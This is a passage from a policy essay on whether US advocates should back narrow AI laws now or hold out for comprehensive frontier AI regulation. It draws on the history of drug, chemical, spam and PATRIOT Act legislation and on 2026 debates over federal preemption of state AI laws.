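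Registrations, test results, incident reports and data on compliance costs would provide the information needed to write a better definition. A later law could then cover the models that cause problems and require the tests that detect those problems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting systems for this reason. It adds that reports may show existing regulators how to deal with a problem without new AI-specific powers. That result would be awkward for supporters of a comprehensive bill, though it might be good for the public.

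This kind of learning helps only if someone acts on it before the technology changes again. Evidence about chatbots released in 2024 is of little use for deciding how to test large teams of AI agents in 2026. Congress could require officials to publish what they learn each year and propose amendments, which would at least give the next drafters a recent starting point. Casper and colleagues also point out that a badly chosen threshold does little harm in a process rule, because at worst some companies fill in unnecessary forms.

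### American drug law, 1906 to 1962

American drug regulation grew stronger through all four routes, but slowly. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned false labels and adulterated products, and required labels to disclose certain dangerous ingredients, such as opium and alcohol. It did not require manufacturers to show that a medicine was safe before selling it. The Bureau of Chemistry in the Department of Agriculture enforced the law by finding violations and taking them to court.

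In 1911 the Supreme Court narrowed the already narrow law, ruling that it covered false statements about what a medicine contained but not false claims that the medicine cured disease. Congress banned those claims the following year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to defraud people, which was difficult if the seller said they believed in the product.

Officials learned exactly where the law was weak by enforcing it for a quarter of a century. By 1933 the bureau had become the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and its staff helped draft a stronger law to replace it. They also assembled an exhibition of harmful products that they had no power to remove from sale, including a tonic containing radium and an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. A reporter called the exhibition the "Chamber of Horrors". But makers of patent medicines fought the bill, and it was still stuck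 in Congress four years later.

In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and the company had not tested the mixture for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA sent almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists to trace the bottles, and they recovered most of the supply. The FDA had the authority to seize the product because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, when it contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no grounds to seize it.

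In June 1938, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The bill that had stalled since 1933 had not contained that requirement. The disaster therefore brought votes for the prepared bill and also led Congress to add the provision for which people now remember the law. The FDA contributed by limiting the deaths, explaining them convincingly and having the rest of the bill ready.

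The 1938 law still favoured the manufacturer, which could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, and the file went to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had just joined the agency. Kelsey repeatedly told the company that its safety evidence was inadequate, and each time the 60 days began again. She also wanted an explanation for British reports of nerve damage. In late 1961 doctors in West Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed roughly 10,000 children around the world but very few in the United States, where Merrell had only given it to doctors for trials.

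Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959, and by the summer of 1962 his colleagues had stripped his bill of most of its force. In July the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story on its front page. Congress unanimously passed a revived bill in October. The law required manufacturers to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and barred them from selling it until the FDA approved it. It left out Kefauver's proposals on prices and patents.

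Thalidomide was a scandal about safety, but the main new requirement concerned effectiveness, which reformers had wanted before anyone in Congress had heard of the drug. Kingdon expected policy entrepreneurs to use crises this way. The 1938 law, passed after an earlier disaster, also helped make thalidomide an unusually persuasive near miss for Americans. They could see photographs of injured children abroad and a named official who had used her power under that law to keep the drug off the market at home.

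Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, that much of the agency's strength came from its reputation among doctors, scientists, politicians and the companies it regulated. Such a reputation takes years of visible work to build, so the FDA could not have had one in 1937 or 1962 without an earlier law. But the agency's skill was not enough to pass either of the stronger laws. Both bills were stalled or gutted until people saw children harmed. The history therefore supports both passing narrow laws early and the view that large laws need a shock.

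This precedent is less encouraging about speed, since 32 and 24 years passed between the three laws. After each disaster, the country was still able to pass a stronger law. Supporters of narrow AI laws need either the same process to move many times faster or the early law to prevent the worst outcome by itself.

### Do small laws lead to larger ones?

Psychologists have studied a similar question in individuals. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned women in California and asked them a few questions about household soap. Three days later they asked to send five or six men to the house for two hours to list every product in it. About 53% of these women agreed, compared with 22% of women who had not been called before. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect.

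Later experiments gave weaker support. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983), a meta-analysis by Arthur Beaman and colleagues, found mixed evidence, with some experiments showing the opposite effect. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested the reverse technique, in which the large request comes first. They asked students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. After refusing, half agreed to take a group to the zoo once, compared with 17% of students who heard only the smaller request. By that logic, proposing a comprehensive bill first might help a narrow one pass.

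None of these experiments is strong evidence about Congress. They involve one person deciding within days, whereas legislators bargain with one another over years and answer to voters and donors. Psychologically, passing a narrow law could make a stronger one either more or less likely, so the argument for narrow laws has to rest on institutions and information.

History is better evidence, but it is hard to tell whether an early law caused a later one or whether growing public concern caused both. In a hypothetical group of 100 states, voters worry about AI in 50 and do not in the other 50. A narrow law passes in 60% of the worried states and 20% of the unworried ones. A strong law later passes in 50% of the worried states and 10% of the unworried ones, and these rates are the same whether or not a state passed a narrow law first. Of the 40 states with a narrow law, 40% would then pass a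 strong one, compared with only 23% of the other 60. A researcher who compared the two groups would find a large difference, although the narrow laws had no effect.

A trend in public concern can explain why governments want stronger laws over time, but not everything that happened in the drug cases. People with legal authority traced Massengill's bottles and questioned Merrell's evidence, and their work affected what Congress knew and how many people died. The evidence is therefore stronger that narrow laws improve the response to a shock than that they make strong laws more likely without one.

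### Narrow bills stall too

This argument depends on Congress passing a narrow bill when advocates ask for one, and the bill to require screening of synthetic DNA suggests that it won't. Companies make DNA to order, and a customer could try to buy the parts of a dangerous virus. On 29 January 2026 Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. It would make these companies check orders and customers, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that the bill provides for audits and adversarial tests of the screening.

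Few bills appear to have better prospects. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes a rare combination of bipartisan concern about security and industry support for compulsory screening, but also lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles. Seven months after the bill was introduced, the Senate Commerce Committee had not marked it up. At least two other bipartisan or related proposals partly overlapped with it.

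Some of the delay may reflect progress by the executive branch. A new federal policy requires screening in federally funded science, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could extend this requirement to everyone else using text that already exists. But the more likely causes are scarce committee time and the lack of a recent attack to make this bill urgent. A narrow bill can need a focusing event almost as much as a comprehensive one.

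Legislators could meet victims of the harm that the TAKE IT DOWN Act addresses. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored it after teenagers used AI to make fake nude pictures of classmates. The Senate passed it in December 2024, too late for the House to act, and again in February 2025. The House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. The first lady had campaigned for it, and several large platforms supported it.

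So Congress can pass an AI law quickly when the harm is familiar, the victims are sympathetic and the affected companies do not object. It is harder to see how this law prepares the way for regulating frontier models. Enforcing the removal rule will teach the Federal Trade Commission how platforms handle complaints, but not how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Cruz and Klobuchar worked together on the law but still did not agree on a frontier AI bill in September 2026.

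Advocates therefore have to ask what a narrow law would build and how much of their own effort it would take. Endorsing a bill that is already moving takes an organisation very little effort. Drafting one and finding sponsors can take years, as it has for supporters of DNA screening. Some people who want an international ban on superintelligence welcome weak laws whenever they pass but spend most of their own effort on strong ones. They think strong rules would do far more good and that time may be short, though they admit that the case for putting narrow laws first is reasonable.

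## How a weak compromise can block a stronger law

A narrow law can leave its supporters worse off than no law at all. If it sets a federal ceiling, it cancels stricter state laws. It may also persuade voters and legislators that Congress has dealt with the problem. Even if everyone stays worried, it may improve existing policy just enough that the senators who decide close votes refuse anything much stronger. People who warn about lock-in often mean all three problems, but each has a different remedy. For example, removing the federal ceiling protects state laws but doesn't prevent complacency.

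### How existing law limits the next bill

In 1978 Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal explained why a bad fallback helps whoever writes the proposal. In their model, one side makes a proposal and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback policy, which political scientists call the status quo point, stays in force. Romer and Rosenthal later tested the model on school-budget referendums in Oregon. A voter who wanted a modest school budget might still approve a lavish one if rejecting it would leave the schools with almost nothing, so a lower fallback let a school board ask for more.

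Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) applies similar reasoning to Congress. Krehbiel lines up legislators by how much change they want and identifies the member whose vote a bill needs to pass. In the Senate that is usually the 60th most willing member, because ending debate takes 60 votes. If the president threatens a veto, it is the 67th. When existing law already suits that member, it stays in place even if a clear majority wants to change it. Krehbiel calls the range of policies stuck this way the gridlock interval.

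If all 54 Democrats expected in the next Senate back a stricter AI bill, the deciding senator will be the sixth most willing Republican, or the thirteenth if President Trump threatens a veto.

To see how an early law affects later bills, suppose strictness runs from 0 (no regulation of frontier AI) to 10 (the strictest law anyone in Congress would propose). The deciding senator prefers 3 and accepts any bill at least as close to 3 as current law is. If current law is at 0, a bill as strict as 6 can pass, because both are three points from 3. More generally, if the senator prefers p and current law is at q, where q < p, the strictest bill that can pass is 2p − q.

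| Current law | Strictest bill that can pass if the deciding senator prefers 3 | Strictest bill that can pass if a shock moves the senator to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |

Each point of strictness in an early law lowers the strictest bill that can pass later by one point. A law at 3 gives the deciding senator exactly what they want, so nothing stricter can pass until they change their mind. A shock reverses most of this loss. If an advocate wants a law at 8 and expects a shock to move the senator to 5, they lose nothing from an early law at 2 and only one point from an early law at 3.

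The example's main assumption is that the advocate controls which bill the senator votes on. But an advocate with that control would have no reason to accept a law at 2 today, because they could move the law from 0 to 6. Congress passes weak laws because someone else, usually a committee chair or a party leader, decides what comes to a vote. If that person prefers 3 and is still in charge after the shock, they will offer 3 whether current law is at 0 or 2, so the advocate gains nothing by having refused the early law. Refusing it helps only if someone else is likely to control the agenda by then.

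In Krehbiel's own model, nobody controls the agenda. Members can amend the bill, so it ends up as close to the median member's preference as the deciding senator will allow. Suppose that after a shock the median member prefers 7 and the deciding senator prefers 5. A bill at 7 could then pass whether current law was at 0, 2 or 3. An early law would weaken the later bill only if it were stricter than 3.

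The scale also leaves out much of what senators care about. A senator might like audits but hate licences, and the scale reduces both to one number. It also assumes that senators judge a bill only by its content, but the Democrats who refused Jon Husted's data-centre bill in September also knew that passing it might help him keep his seat. Finally, it assumes that an early law doesn't change anyone's opinion. If a few years of experience with a law at 3 moved the deciding senator from 3 to 4, a bill at 5 could pass without a shock. American drug regulators changed opinions in roughly this way, although it took decades and two disasters.

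Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, add uncertainty about who will hold power later. In their model, today's leaders should hold back if those who will propose future bills and those who can veto them are likely to be on the same side, whether for or against reform. Otherwise, leaders should pass what they can now.

If the leader and the deciding senator will both favour reform, holding back leaves a bad law in place, which makes it easier to pass a big change. If both will oppose reform, a moderate law can be the safer choice because it is harder to repeal. Suppose Congress passes a law at 8 during a panic, and the deciding senator then goes back to preferring 3. A hostile leader could repeal the law completely, because 0, or no law, is closer to 3 than 8 is. If Congress had passed a law at 4, the same senator would accept nothing weaker than 2. John Coffee's account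 of how Congress and regulators cut back crisis laws is another reason for advocates to consider this risk before they ask for the strictest bill a crisis will allow.

Under this model, it makes sense to pass whatever bills can get through in 2027 and 2028, when a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president. Someone who expects one party to control Congress and the presidency from 2029 has more reason to wait for a stronger law.

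### Does a small measure satisfy people?

The deciding senator may also become less willing to support a stronger law if a small law makes voters less worried. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on how a mild climate policy affects support for a costly one. The costly policy was a tax of $40 on each ton of carbon emissions, and the mild one was a "nudge" that would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. In the first experiment, 201 people imagined that they were policymakers. Of those who could either pass the tax or do nothing, 70% passed the tax. Of those who could also pass the nudge, instead of the tax or alongside it, only 55% passed the tax.

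People seem to have treated the energy nudge as a substitute for the tax. In another experiment with about 800 people, Hagmann and colleagues tested whether people just dislike passing two policies at once. They offered some participants an unrelated nudge that enrolled workers in a pension plan, and support for the tax stayed at 44%. When they offered the energy nudge, support fell from 45% to 26%.

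People trained in policy behaved similarly. Hagmann and colleagues surveyed 641 graduates of a public-policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy. Support for the tax was 76% when it came first and 59% when people had already decided on the nudge. In the earlier version of this experiment, the order made no comparable difference to support for the nudge, which suggests that asking for a strong measure first does not put people off a weak one.

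The size of the effect varied, and in some versions it was too small to distinguish from chance. It was also easy to remedy. In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70% when the tax came first and 60% when it followed the nudge. When people learned that the nudge would cut emissions only slightly, support rose to 72%, and they still liked the nudge about as much.

Advocates of a whistleblower law could follow this example by saying, whenever they promote it, that it would not require anyone to test a dangerous model. But sponsors want credit for solving problems, and a senator who has spent two years on a bill is unlikely to say publicly that it does very little.

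Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies can weaken demand for a law by regulating themselves. In their experiments, modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict government rules among voters, environmental activists and government officials. According to Malhotra's (2019) plain-language summary, participants rated their support for a measure such as a ban on plastic food and drink packaging, read about a voluntary plan, and then rated their support again. The plan varied in how many companies took part (half or all of the industry) and how much recycled plastic they promised (30% or 70%).

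The share of companies taking part mattered more than what they promised. Malhotra and colleagues used the results to simulate contests over regulation. With no voluntary plan, the side that wanted regulation won in 68% of cases. That fell to 16% when every company made a weak promise and to 4% when every company made a strong one. A strong promise from half the industry made only a slight difference. An industry can therefore remove most of the pressure for a law with only a weak promise, provided every company joins in.

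The voluntary White House Accord is broad in this sense. A narrow law would be even broader because it would bind every frontier developer, and people may find a law more reassuring than a promise. But nobody has tested whether that is true for AI, and Democrats kept competing over AI plans after the companies signed the Accord.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a company that faces both a regulator and activists who can organise a boycott. The company regulates itself to avoid public regulation, and the activists keep the boycott going to make public regulation more likely. If AI works in a similar way, advocates who stop campaigning after a small win give up some of the pressure that produced it.

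Some evidence points the other way. In experiments on practices such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry, an announcement by companies could increase support for a law requiring the practice, perhaps because it led people to think the issue needs regulation. The effect depended on people's political views. Like most of the evidence here, these experiments recorded opinions soon after people read about a measure. A narrow AI law could satisfy people for a month without affecting a vote three years later. That satisfaction would matter most if Congress passed the law in the middle of a crisis, when a stronger bill also had a chance of passing.

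### Forty years of the Toxic Substances Control Act

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 is a common example of a weak law that lasted. It largely banned polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of toxic industrial chemicals, and gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority over tens of thousands of other chemicals. The law was fairly comprehensive on paper, but it let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market without a safety review. To make a company test one of them, the EPA generally had to show that it might pose an unreasonable risk, which is hard to do without test results. To restrict one, the agency had to choose the least burdensome rule that would protect people adequately.

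In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most products containing asbestos under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not properly considered milder options. The EPA then largely stopped trying to ban existing chemicals under the act. After failing with asbestos, it had little hope of banning less notorious chemicals.

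Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a reform bill in the Senate in 2005 and kept trying to pass reform until his death in 2013. Congress passed a law named after him in June 2016, with large majorities from both parties. The law requires the EPA to review existing chemicals by set deadlines and decide whether new ones are safe enough before companies sell them. The agency can also order tests without first finding a risk.

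State laws helped end the deadlock. The 1976 act generally let states restrict a chemical until the EPA acted on it. The EPA seldom did, so California, Maine, Washington and other states wrote their own rules. Chemical manufacturers came to prefer a stronger federal system to a growing number of state ones, and they got broader preemption of state rules in return for their support. Under the 2016 law, a state generally cannot impose a new restriction on a chemical during the EPA's full review of it.

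The 1976 act may have delayed a good law by 40 years, but without it Congress might have passed nothing for a long time. The history is better evidence of what makes a weak law easier to replace. If the original act had stopped states from writing stricter rules, manufacturers would have had much less reason to accept a new law.

### The CAN-SPAM Act and California

Congress set a ceiling, or something close to one, on state laws against junk email. In September 2003 California passed a law that would have banned unsolicited commercial email unless the recipient had agreed to receive it, and would have let recipients sue for $1,000 a message. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2004.

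President Bush signed the federal CAN-SPAM Act on 16 December 2003, and it took effect the same day California's law would have. The federal act let companies send commercial email to anyone until that person asked them to stop. It banned false headers and misleading subject lines, and required a working way to opt out. Ordinary recipients could not sue under it. It overrode state laws that expressly regulated commercial email, except where they dealt with falsehood or deception, so the core of California's law never came into force.

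The act passed almost unanimously, and many of the legislators who voted for it no doubt thought they were fighting spam. In California, it replaced a strict law with a permissive one two weeks before the strict one would have taken effect. Congress has not passed a stronger general law on spam since. Lock-in is only part of the explanation. Email filters also improved, so most people stopped seeing the worst spam, and this probably reduced the pressure on Congress. Nothing similar is likely to hide the harms of frontier AI from the public.

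### The Great American AI Act

The main dispute over federal AI law is now about the same kind of bargain. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have required audits of the leading AI companies twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Sponsors publish discussion drafts to collect objections before they introduce a bill.

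In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026), who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI but concludes that passing it as written would do more harm than good.

The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal testing centre and made it more like a regulator. Developers would have had to publish their safety plans and a description of each new model's abilities and test results, report serious incidents, and hire outside auditors. The centre would have licensed those auditors and set their conflict-of-interest rules.

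Bullock disagrees with some critics who thought the federal duties would add little to the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois already have. Illinois requires audits, but companies choose and pay their auditors, and the law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for those auditors, who could compete to be the least demanding. California requires developers to publish a safety plan but has no realistic way to demand a good one. Bullock's example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complied by publishing a short plan written in general terms. A federal agency with the power to set minimum standards could reject such a plan.

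The draft still fell well short of a comprehensive bill. Its whistleblower section protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law. The draft let the government penalise a company for failing to hire an auditor, but did not make clear what would happen if the auditor found the company's safety measures inadequate. Trahan's office told Bullock that it might be willing to fix both problems.

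### What the draft would have taken from the states

The preemption clause covered any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It exempted laws that apply to everyone, such as fraud laws, and rules about what happens after a company releases a model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes the clause could displace the three state laws on frontier developers. Some supporters thought it would displace little else.

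Bullock doubts that courts would read it so narrowly. The CAN-SPAM Act displaces only laws that "expressly" regulate the subject, so a court looks mainly at the state law's text. The phrase "specifically regulating" might lead a court to also consider what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. A state chatbot law might similarly apply to companies that offer chatbots to the public but be impossible to obey unless developers change how they train the model.

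On this reading, the draft would probably have displaced a Texas ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, a California law on disclosing training data, and Colorado's rules on automated decisions. It would also have put at risk state laws meant to protect children from harmful chatbots. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, however, reported that California's chatbot and deepfake laws would survive. Nobody could be sure which laws would stand, because no federal preemption law had used the phrase before and courts had never interpreted it. Because of that uncertainty, a state legislature may drop a bill that it expects to spend years defending in court.

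Bullock worries even more about laws that states have not written yet. As AI becomes more dangerous, states will probably pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have had no chance in 2026, and a three-year ceiling would prevent many of them. State laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones, so Congress could block the states and then fail to pass new laws itself, leaving a framework designed for 2026 in place for much longer.

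On the scale used earlier, existing state laws might rate 2 and the draft's federal duties 3. As a rough estimate, if state laws would become steadily stricter over the next three years without a ceiling, the exchange is worth it only if they would end up below 4. If they reached 3, they would average 2.5 over the period, and the federal deal would be better. If they reached 5, they would average 3.5, and the ceiling would be a loss. This calculation probably makes the ceiling look better than it is, because the ceiling would hold state laws back most in the third year, when models will be most capable. But it also ignores the value of giving a federal agency several years of experience.

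### Who objected, and how the sponsors replied

Safety groups attacked the clause immediately. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and said the draft turned a floor set by the states into a federal ceiling, Roll Call reported. His group was already running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose preemption. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of big tech companies, made the same objection. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the attempt but thought the states should continue to lead.

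Labour unions and consumer advocates joined the opposition, according to Tech Times, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Their AI commission said it did "not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock asks which bill does, since most earlier federal proposals offered much less. This is a fair comparison between federal bills, but it doesn't address the case for keeping the state laws.

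A year earlier, in May 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress to oppose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and that July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill. The vote is weak evidence of how many senators would reject every bargain of this kind, because the moratorium offered the states almost nothing in return, while the Obernolte-Trahan draft offered a real federal framework.

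Trahan defended the draft as a partnership. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) explained that state attorneys general could choose to receive the confidential information that companies and auditors gave the federal government, and could enforce the federal rules. A state could therefore still take a company to court if a future administration ignored violations. That is a useful protection against the quiet weakening that Coffee describes, but it would cover only the rules that Congress and federal agencies had written. If a state found a new danger in how developers build their models, it could not write its own rule to address it.

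Bullock also thinks many opponents underestimate the downsides of having no federal law. On 12 June, eight days after the draft appeared, the Trump administration used export-control powers to forbid Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock takes no firm view on whether the decision was right, but objects that officials improvised it under laws written for other purposes and gave the company no fair process. If Congress does nothing, the executive branch will probably keep regulating frontier AI case by case. The status quo point may therefore be stricter than 0 on some days that nobody outside the White House can predict.

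### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors responded to some of the criticism. On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with five cosponsors, including Trahan. It kept the draft's provisions on the most advanced models and set duties that grow with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It also set uniform national standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, to avoid differing state rules.

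Some people who had worried about the draft changed their minds. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies, said that the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" should give people confidence that Congress was learning quickly, according to Capitol Releases. Refusing the June draft had therefore produced a better text within seven weeks, without a disaster or a change in control of Congress. But many Democrats and safety groups still objected to what remained of the preemption clause.

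Bullock had suggested a compromise that might have kept more state laws in place. Congress could displace only those that did the same job as the new federal ones. Federal audit rules would replace Illinois's audit rules, for example, but leave laws on children and chatbots alone. Bullock expected most of the AI safety community, and perhaps child-safety groups, to support such a bill or at least stay neutral. It would also be easier to pass, because defenders of popular child-safety laws would have no reason to fight it.

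Even this narrower exchange would stop states from writing stricter rules on frontier audits. Whether that matters depends on whether the federal agency can raise the minimum audit standard by itself. If it can, federal law can become stricter without another Senate vote, and it matters much less whether the deciding senator is content with the existing law. But an agency with that power can also lower the standard. If the agency were hostile, advocates would have no way to get stricter rules for as long as states were barred from writing them.

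### Leicht's case for a deal

Anton Leicht thinks safety advocates should have tried harder to trade preemption for safety rules. His *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, written before the midterms, proposes an agreement between safety advocates and "accelerationists", who want AI to develop quickly with little regulation. Congress would pass narrow but strong rules for frontier AI and, in return, override a wider range of state laws, including some unrelated to frontier safety.

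The argument depends on a prediction that voters will care mainly about jobs and children as AI affects more people. Unions and child-safety groups, which don't need a law on frontier models, would then become more powerful than safety advocates or accelerationists. Unions, child-safety groups and safety advocates could all agree to oppose a broad moratorium because each had state laws it wanted to protect, but they would find it much harder to agree on what to pass. If a large AI bill needed one more vote, its sponsors would drop the frontier safety clauses before anything that voters recognise.

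Leicht thinks money made this worse. Leading the Future, a political committee linked to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began with $100 million. The committee could tell congressional offices to stop talking to frontier safety groups, and many offices would see little reason to risk defying it. It would have more trouble frightening legislators away from protecting children, because that is popular. A deal would let both sides spend their money on something more useful than fighting each other.

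Leicht recommended that safety advocates accept no less than light testing of models before release or some regulation of the companies as a whole. A federal copy of California's SB 53 would not be enough, because advocates would damage their alliances to get something the states already had. They would also have to resist adding clauses on other AI harms to please their allies.

Leicht argued in *The Night Before Preemption* that opponents of preemption could win by delaying, because regulation was popular and voting to block state laws looked worse every month. But delay would not get a good bill passed, and Leicht thought an imperfect deal could be better for safety advocates than another adjournment.

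The events of 2026 support only part of this. Leicht saw no obvious way for public concern about frontier safety itself to grow, yet the alarm in September was about frontier safety. Leicht was right that alarm about AI does not automatically help the people who worry about catastrophe. The alarm produced no frontier AI law, while the charge on data centres, which was driven by concern over voters' power bills, did pass.

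The election also made a weak deal less attractive. Leicht had warned against waiting for the new Congress, partly because a bill backed by one party would struggle in the Senate. Such a bill will still struggle, but Democrats will at least decide which bill senators vote on. The model described earlier suggests that refusing a weak bargain is the better choice now, because control of the agenda is about to move to people who want a stronger law.

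### From a ceiling to a floor

In November 2026, the month her party won both chambers, Trahan moved from backing a federal ceiling on state AI rules to backing a floor that states could exceed. A floor would remove the objection that united safety groups, unions and state officials against the June draft.

It would also remove preemption, which Republicans were supposed to get in return. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept it. The Republican senators whose votes Democrats need may ask for something else, such as lighter duties for smaller developers or legal protection for companies that pass an audit. Or they may prefer existing law to a federal floor.

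A floor is a sensible opening demand, however. In the Hagmann experiments, considering the stronger policy first did not reduce support for the weaker one. Trahan could still settle for a ceiling limited to the subjects that federal law covers, with a sunset clause and an agency that can raise the standards. For someone who wants a comprehensive law later, those terms matter more than small differences in how strict the first law is.

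## What advocates lose by seeming to wait for a disaster

Advocates who turn down a weak bill and keep a stronger one ready risk their reputation. If they bring the stronger bill back right after a disaster, legislators may suspect that they had hoped for one, or would have used any disaster to pass the bill, and that suspicion can hurt the advocates even if it is false.

Advocates' motives matter because legislators can't check most of what they hear about frontier AI. Few could judge whether a particular test would have caught a dangerous model. As gabsherm points out, members of Congress tend to take cues from people they already trust, often their own staff, before they listen to outside experts. An outsider therefore has to convince people who are also wondering what the outsider stands to gain.

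A small calculation shows how much suspicion can cost. Suppose a bill would have helped to prevent 30% of possible AI disasters. A candid advocate proposes it only after those disasters, while an opportunist proposes it after every one. If a legislator thinks a fraction s of advocates are opportunists, the chance that the bill fits a disaster, given that an advocate says it does, is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7s)

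If the legislator thinks 10% of advocates are opportunists, an advocate's claim that the bill would have helped has an 81% chance of being true. At 50% the chance falls to 46%, and at 90% to 32%, barely more than the 30% the legislator would have assumed without hearing from anyone. Advocates can therefore gain trust by admitting, after some incidents, that their bill would not have helped.

### The PATRIOT Act as a wish list

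Critics of the USA PATRIOT Act had good evidence that the government was using the attacks of 11 September 2001 to get powers it already wanted. In 1996 Congress had removed expanded wiretap authority from an anti-terrorism law, which RCR Wireless' *D. C. NOTES* credited to Bob Barr, a Georgia Republican. In 2000 the public learned of Carnivore, an FBI system for monitoring internet traffic. The FBI justified it under a law about recording the numbers dialled from a telephone, and it was unclear whether that law covered the internet. The Justice Department's promised review was unfinished when the attacks came. The PATRIOT Act then settled the question of the law's coverage in the FBI's favour, according to EPIC's *USA Patriot Act*, a privacy group's history of the law.

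The Justice Department also asked for power to freeze a defendant's assets before conviction, even assets unrelated to the alleged crime. Congress had refused this for years and refused again. Russ Feingold, a Wisconsin Democrat, called the request an attempt to "take advantage of the emergency situation" in *Statement Of U.S. Senator Russ Feingold On The Anti-Terrorism Bill* (2001). The administration had sent Congress its bill on 19 September and wanted it passed by the 21st. According to EPIC, Attorney General John Ashcroft warned that more attacks were coming and that Congress might be to blame if it delayed.

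Feingold cast the only Senate vote against the act, but some of the president's allies had similar complaints. James Sensenbrenner, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, called the original proposal "a wish list of a lot of things they always wanted", according to PBS NewsHour's *Ashcroft Urges Swift Passage of Anti-Terrorism Bill* (2001). He and the committee's senior Democrat wrote a somewhat narrower bill.

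A proposal can be old because people saw the danger early. *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I* (Wong, 2005), a draft legislative history, examines a related measure that the Senate passed two days after the attacks. Earlier terrorism commissions had recommended most of the measure's provisions, and nearly half had passed the Senate about eighteen months before. The Department of Justice argued in 2005 that many parts of the PATRIOT Act simply updated the law for new technology. Feingold supported some of them, such as letting the FBI seize voicemail with a warrant. His better objection was that the government had presented the bill as a response to terrorism, but several provisions applied to every federal criminal investigation.

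This mismatch caused trouble later. In June 2003 The Washington Times reported that the department was using the new powers in cases unrelated to terrorism. The next month the House voted 309–118 to cut off money for "sneak-and-peek" searches, in which agents search a home and tell the owner afterwards. The department had drafted a second bill with further powers, but the Los Angeles Times' *Planned Sequel to Patriot Act Losing Audience* reported that one person familiar with the department's plans called the proposal "dead". Barr, who had voted for the act, said in 2008 that the Bush administration "deceived me" about how it would use the law, according to OnTheIssues' *Bob Barr on Homeland Security*.

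Some of the surveillance powers also had a sunset clause, so the government had to defend them again. Congress postponed their expiry from December 2005 to March 2006 while it argued over renewal, and it fought over them again in 2011 and 2015. When news broke in 2013 that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, Feingold repeated the charge that much of the act had been "an FBI wish list", TheBlaze (2013) reported. Congress ended the bulk collection two years later.

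Still, the Justice Department got most of what it wanted and kept it. The House's measure on secret searches never became law, and in 2006 Congress made most of the temporary powers permanent. Distrust also wasn't the only reason the second bill failed. The Los Angeles Times noted that a congressional report on the intelligence agencies' mistakes before the attacks had made some members reluctant to give the agencies more power.

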